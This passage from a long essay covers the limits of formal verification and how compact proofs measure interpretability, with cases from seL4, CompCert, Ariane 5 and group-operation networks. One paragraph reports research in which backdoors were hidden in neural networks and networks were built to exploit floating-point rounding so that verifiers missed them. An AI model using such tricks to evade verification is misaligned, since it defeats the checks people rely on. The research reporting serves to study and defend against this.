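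Suppose a thermometer is connected to a program that looks up a fan speed in a table with rows 0 to 100. The thermometer guarantees a whole number from 0 to 100 if its supply voltage is between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. The program guarantees a speed of at most 3,000 turns a minute if it receives a whole number from 0 to 100. Together they guarantee a permitted fan speed as long as the voltage is in range, which somebody still has to ensure. An engineer can swap the thermometer for another model without redoing the program's proof, provided the new one meets the same contract. If the new one reports −5 on a cold day, the program's proof is still valid but no longer applies.

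Contracts need more care when each part's input depends on the other's output. Suppose two pumps adjust once a minute, each setting its flow to half the other's previous flow plus 5 litres. Each pump then satisfies the contract "if the other's last flow was at most 10, mine will be at most 10". These contracts alone don't guarantee that both flows stay within 10. If pump A starts at 50, pump B's next flow is 30, and neither pump has broken its contract, because B's contract applies only when A's last flow was at most 10. The argument also needs a starting point. If both pumps start at 0, both are within the limit after one minute, and therefore after two, and so on.

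The layers of a neural network run in a fixed order, so a researcher with a contract for each layer could combine the contracts without this complication. But a language model that generates one word at a time has a loop, because its earlier output becomes part of its input.

### Adding detail only when a proof fails

In 2000 the computer scientist Edmund Clarke and colleagues published counterexample-guided refinement, a procedure for deciding how much of a program a proof has to describe. A verification tool starts with a crude model that can do everything the program can do, and perhaps more. If the model never breaks the required property, neither does the program, and the tool stops. Otherwise the tool finds a run in which the model breaks the property and checks whether the program could behave that way. If it could, the tool has found a bug; if not, the tool adds enough detail to the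 model to rule out that run and tries again.

Suppose a program starts with x = 1, repeatedly adds 2, and after each step divides 100 by x − 10. It would divide by zero if x were ever 10. A verification tool whose model of the program records only that x is positive can't rule this out, so it raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the real program goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and skips 10. The tool then adds to the model whether x is odd or even. Since x starts odd and adding 2 keeps it odd, x can never be 10. This completes the proof, although the model doesn't contain the value of x. If the program added 3 each time, it would go 1, 4, 7, 10, and the alarm would be real.

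This is close to the philosophers' rule of keeping only the details that make a difference, with the advantage that a computer can apply it. The stopping point depends on the property. Someone who wants to know when x first passes 1,000 needs to know more than whether x is odd or even. The tool may keep refining forever, since no procedure can settle every question about every program.

In 2020 Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz adapted the procedure to neural networks. They merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. If the smaller network always stays under some limit, the original does too. If it doesn't, they check whether the original also exceeds the limit, and if not, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. A proof that succeeds early shows that the differences between the merged neurons don't matter for this limit, but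 may reveal little else about how the network works.

### What the proof of seL4 leaves out

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. The proof excludes whole classes of common errors in that code, such as writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory.

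seL4's web page *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes on trust. The proof assumes that the kernel's ARM assembly code is correct. This code is about 340 lines of instructions for one type of processor, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. The proof also begins only after the kernel has loaded and reached a consistent starting state, so it omits about 1,200 lines of boot code. The developers have reviewed both parts thoroughly by hand.

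Other assumptions concern the hardware. The processor has to behave as the formal model predicts, and no other device may overwrite the kernel. Many network cards and disk controllers can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver for one of them could cause it to overwrite the kernel. According to seL4's developers, such a driver needs its own proof for the kernel's proof to hold. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, but the person who installs the driver has to supply the guarantee.

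The developers' proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel. They know this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing, and the time an operation takes can reveal something about the data. The theorem is still correct, but only for the channels in the model.

The part most open to human error concerns virtual memory, the system that translates the addresses programs use into physical ones. The developers worked out which conditions would make memory behave normally while the kernel runs, then proved that the kernel meets them. The checker can't detect a missing condition, so, as they write, "You have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions."

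The stopping point for seL4's proofs has moved since 2009. The first proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into the processor's instructions, was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, although parts of that tool give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. Not every platform has every proof, and seL4's developers warn that users may expect behaviour that no proof covers.

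The developers argue that their list is an advantage because someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. They also expect faults to come from these pieces much more often than from the checker.

### Where testers found the bugs

Two studies of other verified programs support that expectation. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They translated each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

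One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its steps preserve a program's meaning. Its first silent error was in translating a function that tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1. This is true, but the translated program evaluated it as false because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which processed the source code before the verified steps began. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to cover much of that work.

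Another problem was in the formal model of a processor. CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the field for that number holds only 16 bits, so it can't go below −32,768. The model left out this limit on the assumption that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject numbers outside the range. The assembler did reject them, so the gap didn't lead to a faulty program.

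Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in the middle of CompCert, where the verified optimisations take place, after about six years of processor time. They had designed Csmith to find bugs in that part of a compiler, and they found wrong translations there in every other compiler they tested. This is strong evidence for the proofs, but Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory, so they didn't test how CompCert handles those.

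A comment on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, apparently written by CompCert's developer, says that later testing with Csmith, after CompCert gained 64-bit integers, found several programs that made the compiler stop with an internal error. CompCert's theorem covers only translations that finish, so these failures don't contradict it. Anyone who needs the compiler to finish has to rely on testing.

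In the second study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems and found 16. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement.

| System | In the specification | In the verification tools | In the interface code |
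|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The interface code connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its servers communicated by a method that can do both. Verdi's servers saved a snapshot of their data every 1,000 events but erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data. One Verdi server ran out of memory inside code that came directly from the proof, because the proof didn't limit how much memory the code could use.

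The worst of the tool bugs made verification meaningless. When the theorem prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool ignored the crash message and reported success. The prover packaged with IronFleet did crash, because the developers had included incompatible libraries, so the tool would pass any program, even one that asserted something false.

IronFleet's specification also did not require a server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer discarded repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this requirement. Even so, a bank's customers would need it, because without it a transfer could go through twice.

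None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from a single year for four well-known unverified systems, and 12 were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, and three research prototypes are a small sample. But the location of the 16 bugs is informative, because they were in or next to the interface code, the specification and the auxiliary tools, which typically come to a few hundred lines. The study did not cover the far larger parts of the trusted base, such as the operating system.

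Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit that tests only these places and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its methods is to break the program deliberately and see whether verification fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification is probably incomplete. Researchers can test an explanation of a network similarly, by damaging a part that is important according to the explanation and checking whether the explanation's predictions change as the network's behavior does.

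The problem also occurs outside prototypes. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a formally verified cryptographic library that gave wrong outputs because of a bug in a layer of low-level processor operations. The library's developers attributed the bug to that layer. Symbolic Software, which is sharply critical of them, accepts that this is accurate but considers it misleading, because users received corrupted results either way. Both positions are reasonable, since the proof may not have contained an error, but the term "verified library" suggested that the proof covered more than it did.

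### Old assumptions on a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996 because engineers had trusted software from Ariane 4 under conditions that had changed. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. The unit's software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number was larger, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

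The flight computer then treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

Ariane 4's programmers had thought about this sort of error. They identified seven variables that might be too big to convert and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The calculation that failed had no use after Ariane 5 left the ground.

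In effect, the component had a reasonable contract that included an assumption about the trajectory, but the inquiry board found no justification in the source code for the missing protection. The reused unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory either. Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that engineers should never reuse a component without a written contract, and that a one-line condition on this value could have exposed the problem. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, objected that such a line helps only if somebody checks it against the new trajectory, which the project hadn't done. Garlington is right that writing down an assumption doesn't make it true, but it lets the next engineer know what to check, and Sleipner's designers had no such line.

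### Networks that run on rounded numbers

A neural network verifier tries to prove something about every input in a region, for example that no change of up to 1 per cent in each pixel will alter how a network classifies a photograph. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers and round after each operation.

Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Starting from that number, a computer that adds 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0, but one that subtracts first gets 1. Software may use a different order on a different chip, or even from one run to the next.

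In most networks these differences are far smaller than the gap between the top two logits. They matter near the edge of a verified region, or when somebody has designed the network to exploit them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard demonstrated both problems in 2021. They found inputs that an ordinary trained network misclassified although a verifier had ruled out such errors, and they constructed networks for which a different kind of verifier gave wrong results. In the same year Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor that made a network misbehave on certain inputs, and a leading verifier failed to detect it. Tiny random changes to the weights disabled this backdoor, but Zombori and colleagues expected other attacks to survive that defence.

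Some verifiers avoid errors in their own arithmetic by rounding every bound outwards, as interval methods do. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a verifier correctly bounds the output the network would have with exact arithmetic, but not necessarily the output that a user's computer calculates. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks.

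Szász and colleagues also argue that guarantees about the deployed network take much more computation. A cruder guarantee is cheap, however. When a computer adds up n products in any order, a standard theorem limits the rounding error to

$$\frac{nu}{1-nu}\,\sum_i |w_i x_i|,$$

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For 512 products whose sizes add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0003 in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier can widen each layer's bounds by this amount and carry the wider bounds forward. If the right answer still wins, the order of the additions doesn't matter.

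This method also fails safely. If two of the products are 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, the limit is over 1,000, and the verifier would not certify the network. But the limit is often too loose to be useful. With 16-bit rounding at every step, it rises from 0.0003 to 3.3 in the first example. The theorem also covers only ordinary multiplication and addition, but some software uses faster formulas.

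Another option is to prove the property for one exact sequence of operations and never change that sequence. Engineers can also build networks that use only whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order unless the total becomes too large to store. Jia and Rinard concluded that a reliable verifier has to model rounding either accurately or conservatively, and each of these methods does one or the other.

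Exhaustive tests have the opposite limitation. Running the addition network on all 3,481 inputs accounts for every rounding error, but the result holds only for the hardware and software used. The derivation of the layer's integral is valid on any computer, but it ignores rounding.

### Proofs that no one will read

Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years. With AI, this sort of work takes far less labor. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs.

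The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed them many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. The theorems concern whether the compiled program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

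Nobody can read 180 million lines, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the system can try again. People still have to make sure that the system proved the right theorem and didn't add convenient assumptions. When Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms of the proof language Lean. A separate program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Lean's mathematical library.

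The 64 MB limit is a condition in the contract, and the proof covers every input that meets the contract. No amount of testing could replace the proof, because the number of possible inputs below the limit has more than 150 million digits. But the proof doesn't cover a 65 MB file, so the program's behavior on larger files is taken on trust. Some bugs appear only at large sizes. For instance, a program that counts bytes in a 32-bit variable starts again from zero after about 4 GB, so it could pass every test on small files and corrupt memory on a large one.

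A program that uses one of these libraries can refuse files over the limit with a single comparison. Ariane 5 lacked such a check. If users need larger files, somebody has to extend the proof or accept the risk.

The other conditions are harder to enforce. Each theorem covers one test program, and another program might call different library functions or call them in a different order. The proofs also apply to versions compiled for RISC-V processors and use a model of Linux. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't transfer automatically, even if the C code is the same.

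A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

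Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes an attempt to verify software that runs on x86 processors with glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use. The difficulty is in code that programmers normally take for granted. For example, a simple RISC-V function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions, while the version glibc selected on the test machine has 316. The resulting proof covers a complete run of a program, but it assumes one specific processor and a system that never refuses a request for memory. It also doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

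Even the longest proofs can leave people a lot to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google, November 2026) reported proofs of key security properties for the reference software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. The trusted part is about 1/250 the length of the proof, but three times as long as the C code in the first verified version of seL4. Any error in it could make the theorem weaker than it looks without the checker detecting the problem.

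Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the difficult work has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) worries that there are now too many verified programs for researchers to vet each one as they did seL4 and CompCert. People trusted those two partly because other researchers had reviewed them closely and built on them for years, and both still had bugs. Keles wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved and the parts they still trust.

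## Proof length as a measure of what is unexplained

In interpretability, the length of a proof can indicate how much of a network somebody understands. Anyone can measure a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. A researcher who does understand it should be able to reach a guarantee about its accuracy with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

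### From an explanation to a guarantee

The researcher uses an explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. A mathematical argument shows that, for every network of the same design, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The proof for one network consists of this argument and a complete record of the program's run on that network's weights. The argument is short compared with the record, so the number of operations in the run is a fair measure of the proof's length.

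Two such programs require no explanation of the network. One returns zero for every network, which is a valid but vacuous bound. The other runs the network on all inputs and returns its exact accuracy, which takes a great deal of compute. Gross and colleagues judge the programs in between by how much compute they use and by the tightness of the bound, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

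A program that saves compute by not examining some parts of the network closely has to assume that those parts do as much harm as they can. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 3 over the runner-up, and the program has established only that an unexplained part changes this lead by at most 4. Even if the part actually changes the lead by only 0.1, the program must count the network's answer as wrong, because the argument has to hold for every network of the same design, including one in which the part subtracts 4 on this input. If the program can lower the limit from 4 to 2, it can count the answer as right.

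Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. In an ordinary ablation, a researcher might replace a part's output with its average and see whether the network still works. The average can hide a problem, since a part that adds 4 on half of the inputs and subtracts 4 on the other half averages zero. A pessimal ablation instead uses the most harmful value for each set of inputs that the program treats together. This test is much stricter, and a broadly correct explanation can fail it.

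### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each network had one attention head and no MLP layer. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and each network saw less than 2.5 per cent of them in training. The networks' mean accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

In the first of the networks' two steps, the attention head gives larger numbers more weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network reads its answer from the position of the last number in the sequence, but that number hardly affects this factor. In the sequence 12, 29, 30, 5, for example, 30 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 29 gets nearly all the rest.

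Then the head copies what it attends to by raising the logit of that number above the others. The average difference is about 22, so in the example the logit of 30 should exceed that of 29 by roughly 0.55 × 22, or 12. Copying is unreliable for the numbers from 0 to about 6, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs contain no larger number. The order of the numbers barely matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, the mean accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

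The proof can first be shortened because of the way attention blends its inputs. For the sequence 10, 20, 40, 5, the right answer is 40. When 40 is compared with any wrong answer, each number in the sequence adds a fixed amount for or against 40, apart from small effects of position, and the network scores 40 higher if the total is positive. The total for 10, 20, 40, 5 is halfway between the totals for 10, 10, 40, 5 and 20, 20, 40, 5, so if the network gets both of those sequences right, it must also get 10, 20, 40, 5 right.

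The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also calculates the effects of attention, copying and position once and stores them in tables for reuse. This is the cubic proof, in which the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about four million times less computation than brute force and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

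A proof that uses less computation can't check every combination of three numbers, so for each pair it has to assume the worst case for the third. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 variants of such sub-cubic proofs. Many of them rely on smaller numbers getting much less attention, so that it hardly matters which small number is present. When the largest number and the second largest are too close together for this reasoning to work, the proof counts the network's answer as wrong. In the network they examined most closely, the proof counts the answers for about 7 per cent of inputs as wrong for this reason alone.

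| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without subtracting averages | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The third and fourth rows differ by one trick, which uses a little knowledge to improve the bound. Suppose two quantities are close to k and −k, where k lies between 0 and 10 and depends on the input. Their sum is always close to zero. A program that minimizes each quantity separately gets 0 and −10, so it has to allow for a sum of −10. If the program instead uses the fact that the first quantity depends almost entirely on k, it can move the average for each value of k to the second quantity before minimizing. What remains of both is close to zero. This trick doubled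 the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

### Counting what a proof leaves open

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure the proof relies on is correct. For example, a part that takes a whole number x, with 21 possible values, and returns a number has 21 free parameters if nothing else is known about it. If a researcher knows that it returns a fixed multiple of |x|, the only free parameter is the multiplier.

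Brute force treats the network as a black box with 64⁴ possible inputs and 64 logits for each, which makes 2³⁰ parameters, or about a billion. The cubic proof uses the network's division into attention, copying and a direct path around the attention head. It needs three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two of 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, which Gross and colleagues round to the nearest power of two. The first step in understanding the network therefore removes nearly all of the unexplained dimensions, and later steps remove few. The measure also counts every entry of a table equally, so a 64 × 64 table that only copies has as many dimensions as one full of unrelated numbers until someone finds a way for the proof to use the difference.

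Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They could describe copying in a sentence but could bound it only by multiplying out its matrices. They take this as a sign that they don't fully understand how the matrices produce the copying. That seems plausible, though they may just have missed a clever inequality. A proof's length depends on the prover's ingenuity as well as on what the prover knows about the network.

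The method also implies a stopping rule. A part may stay a black box if opening it would neither shorten the proof nor tighten the bound. For example, Gross and colleagues noticed that the main pattern in the attention scores is nearly constant for different last numbers and rises almost in a straight line with the size of the number attended to, but they did not analyse it further because their proofs didn't require it. This rule is more definite than most of the philosophers' proposals, but as in counterexample-guided refinement, the stopping point depends on the property someone wants to prove.

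There is some evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds. Many sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern, which describes some of the 151 networks more accurately than others. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds tend to be tighter for the networks that fit this description better. In the clearest case, fit accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. But across all the proofs, those that use more understanding have worse bounds, because researchers used the extra understanding to compress the network further and lost accuracy in doing so. A bound is therefore of little use for judging an explanation unless one also knows how long the proof is.

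Proof length counts only the computation needed to check a proof, not to find it. Some of the sub-cubic proofs need a table of how far apart the two largest numbers must be. The simplest way to compute that table takes longer than brute force, but the finished proof only has to include the table and verify it.

Proofs save more computation on longer sequences. Using brute force to check a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.884. Gross and colleagues concede that none of their proofs led to a qualitatively new insight into the networks. The proofs also treat the weights as real numbers, so the effects of rounding must still be taken on trust.

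### How small errors multiply

The shortest proofs have a problem that better bookkeeping may not solve. An attention score comes from multiplying four matrices: one embedding for the last number, one for the number attended to, and two matrices inside the attention head. To save work, the program keeps only the main patterns in each matrix and treats the rest, which looks like random noise, as error.

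In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying the four leftovers together gives an error of at most 1.85 in the difference between two scores. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the true error is almost harmless. But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, and the shortest proofs have to avoid it. Measuring each leftover separately and multiplying the four sizes gives a limit of 43 on the error. Using a measure of size that takes less computation raises the limit to 2,732.

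If the error could be 43, the program could no longer distinguish the largest number from one that is six smaller. A possible error of 2,732 is about six times the full score difference between 0 and 63, so the bound on accuracy becomes vacuous. Gross and colleagues used a more careful method to reduce the low-compute error limit to 97. The last row of the table uses this method for attention.

The worst case grows so quickly because it is the case in which all the errors line up. For example, two unrelated lists might each contain 32 numbers, all either 1 or −1. If we multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the products, most of the products cancel, and the total is typically about √32, or 6, in size. Someone who knows only that every number has size 1 must allow for a total of 32, in case all the signs match. One multiplication therefore makes the worst case about six times too large.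 Multiplying four matrices of such numbers together takes three multiplications, which make the worst case about 180 times too large. The slope argument for the quadrature layer in the addition network was too pessimistic for the same reason.

To show that the errors cancel, the program has to compute something about how the four leftovers fit together. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation. Random numbers cancel only because they happen not to line up. If they are right, a researcher could understand everything that can be understood about a network and still be unable to give a short proof that it works.

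They suggest relaxing the requirement, perhaps by replacing the worst case with a typical case. For the two lists, a typical-case argument would put the total at about 6 unless someone had evidence that the signs match. This would be a mechanistic estimate, not a guarantee, so someone who chose the signs deliberately could make it fail, just as Kahan's function makes an integration routine fail.

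The leftovers in this network were not entirely random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries in the leftovers with random values from the same distribution, the error was typically 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real error, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. A typical-case argument that treated the leftovers as pure noise would therefore have underestimated the error by almost a third. That would have done little harm here, but it might in another network.

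In 2024 they considered it an open question whether compact proofs could work for larger models. They thought most of the difficulty was in finding a faithful explanation of a large model, and that a proof only makes the gaps in that explanation visible. The next test used another kind of small network, for which two groups had already published complete explanations that disagreed.

### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

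A permutation is a way of rearranging items. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. One permutation followed by another is also a permutation, one permutation leaves everything in place, and every permutation can be undone. Mathematicians call any collection of operations with these properties a group. The 120 permutations of five items form a group called S₅. Addition modulo 59 also forms a group, which consists of the 59 rotations of a clock face with 59 hours.

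Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to return the product of two members of a group. For the group S₅, there are 14,400 input pairs. The main network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for the first input and one for the second, adds them and applies ReLU.

Chughtai and colleagues' explanation gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices produces the matrix of the combined permutation. According to them, the network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and multiplies them using ReLU. It then checks every possible answer by multiplying the product by the matrix of that answer's inverse and adding up the diagonal of the result. For the simplest matrices, which shuffle five coordinates, this sum is the number of items that end up where they started. The sum is five for the right answer, because its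 inverse returns every item to its place, and at most three for any other answer.

The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. The sum of the diagonal is then 2 cos k(a + b − c), which is twice the algorithm's score for the answer c.

Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits of their main S₅ network. One is a four-dimensional version of the shuffling matrices, called the standard representation. The other, the sign, gives a permutation 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. When the researchers kept only the part of the logits that these matrices accounted for, the loss on unseen pairs fell by 70 per cent. The lookup tables for the inputs could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17, the number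 the two sets require. The researchers could also extract the matrix of the product from the neurons' outputs.

They did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply two matrices, so the MLP layer remained a black box, as it had in the first accounts of modular addition.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the permutations of five items (S₅) and of six. They started from the numbers that each neuron adds before ReLU. For almost every neuron, these numbers took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all permutations that move a particular item to a particular place.

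One of their examples shows how such a neuron works. Suppose there are five slots in a row. The permutation that acts first moves the item in slot 5 to slot k, and the second moves whatever is in slot m to slot 1. The item from slot 5 ends up in slot 1 only if k and m are the same. The neuron gives slots 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{value of } m - \text{value of } k).$$

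If k = m, the result is zero. If m = 1 and k = 3, the result is 4, which rules out every answer that moves the item from slot 5 to slot 1. If m = 3 and k = 1, ReLU turns −4 into zero, so the neuron doesn't detect the mismatch, but a second neuron with the signs reversed does. Together the two neurons compute an absolute value. There are 25 combinations of a starting slot and a final slot, and the ones that apply determine the answer.

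Stander and colleagues tested this account with causal experiments, in which they changed parts of the network and observed the effect. They concluded that the network uses cosets and that Chughtai and colleagues had misidentified the algorithm. Both papers had passed peer review, and both claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the same kind of network.

### How the two explanations fit together

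Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found that both groups had described the weights correctly but missed how the neurons work together. Their account is easiest to picture for four items. Every permutation of a tetrahedron's four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the tetrahedron onto itself. For five items, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions, and the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues represent its rotations and reflections.

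Once we pick a direction in this space to call "up", each corner has a height. These heights are the neuron values that Stander and colleagues found, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. In the ideal case, the network has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners, and they all use the same up direction.

This is enough to explain why the network gets the right answer. Every candidate answer places all five items, and for each placement there is one neuron that lowers the candidate's logit when its output is positive. If the candidate is right, all five height differences are zero, and so are the outputs of the five neurons. If it is wrong, the differences still add up to zero, because the same five heights appear on both sides of the subtraction. But they are not all zero, so at least one is positive, and the corresponding neuron lowers the candidate's logit.

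In the ideal network, each neuron also raises the logits of all the other candidates by a quarter as much. With the heights above, the right answer then scores 10 and the best wrong answer 7.5. These scores are the same for every pair of inputs, because a different pair only changes which neuron does which job. One run of the ideal network is therefore enough to prove that it is right on all 14,400 pairs.

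Wu and colleagues turned this into a compact proof. Their program takes the real weights and a description that assigns each neuron its matrices and corners, and builds the ideal network from the description. It calculates a limit on how much the real logits can differ from the ideal ones, and counts a pair of inputs as right if that limit is too small to overturn the correct answer's lead in the ideal network. The guarantee holds even if the description is wrong, because a bad description only produces an ideal network too far from the real one to prove anything.

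They trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, but for about half the guaranteed accuracy was zero. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force. The speedup is modest because the group is small, but it grows in proportion to the group's size.

A similar program based only on cosets gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Knowing that a neuron's values cancel when k = m doesn't determine what the values are, how strongly the neuron affects each logit, or what the constant offsets at the output do, so the program had to use the worst case for all of them. Wu and colleagues did not report a separate program for Chughtai and colleagues' explanation, but they say they could not get a useful bound with less computation than brute force from either earlier explanation alone.

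All 100 networks had the regularities that the two earlier groups had found, so a researcher who looked only for those would have thought that every network was understood. But some of the proofs gave a guarantee of zero, so Wu and colleagues looked more closely. In 45 of the networks, they found either that the neurons did not share a single direction or that some pairs of corners were missing. They suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum the way the addition network approximates an integral. The average guarantee for the other 55 networks was 91.7 per cent.

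Their account also explains a puzzling earlier result from Chughtai and colleagues, who found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with the same number of dimensions. The smallest suitable set of corners for the standard representation has 5 members and requires 25 neurons, while the other representation needs 10 corners and 100 neurons. Nobody designed the account to explain this difference in frequency, so the fact that it does is better evidence for it than another good fit to the weights would be.

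Wu and colleagues warn that although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a vacuous one may only mean that somebody translated the explanation into a program badly. The coset account, for example, scored zero even though it is partly right. Causal experiments had the opposite weakness here, since they could have refuted the coset account but their success did little to confirm it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction.

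Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute in their case for grading explanations. (Jaburi also worked on the paper that reconciled the two accounts.) The two groups' observations are compatible, but each group filled the gap between its observations and the network's answers with an algorithm that seemed to fit, and these algorithms conflict.

### Recording what a result depends on

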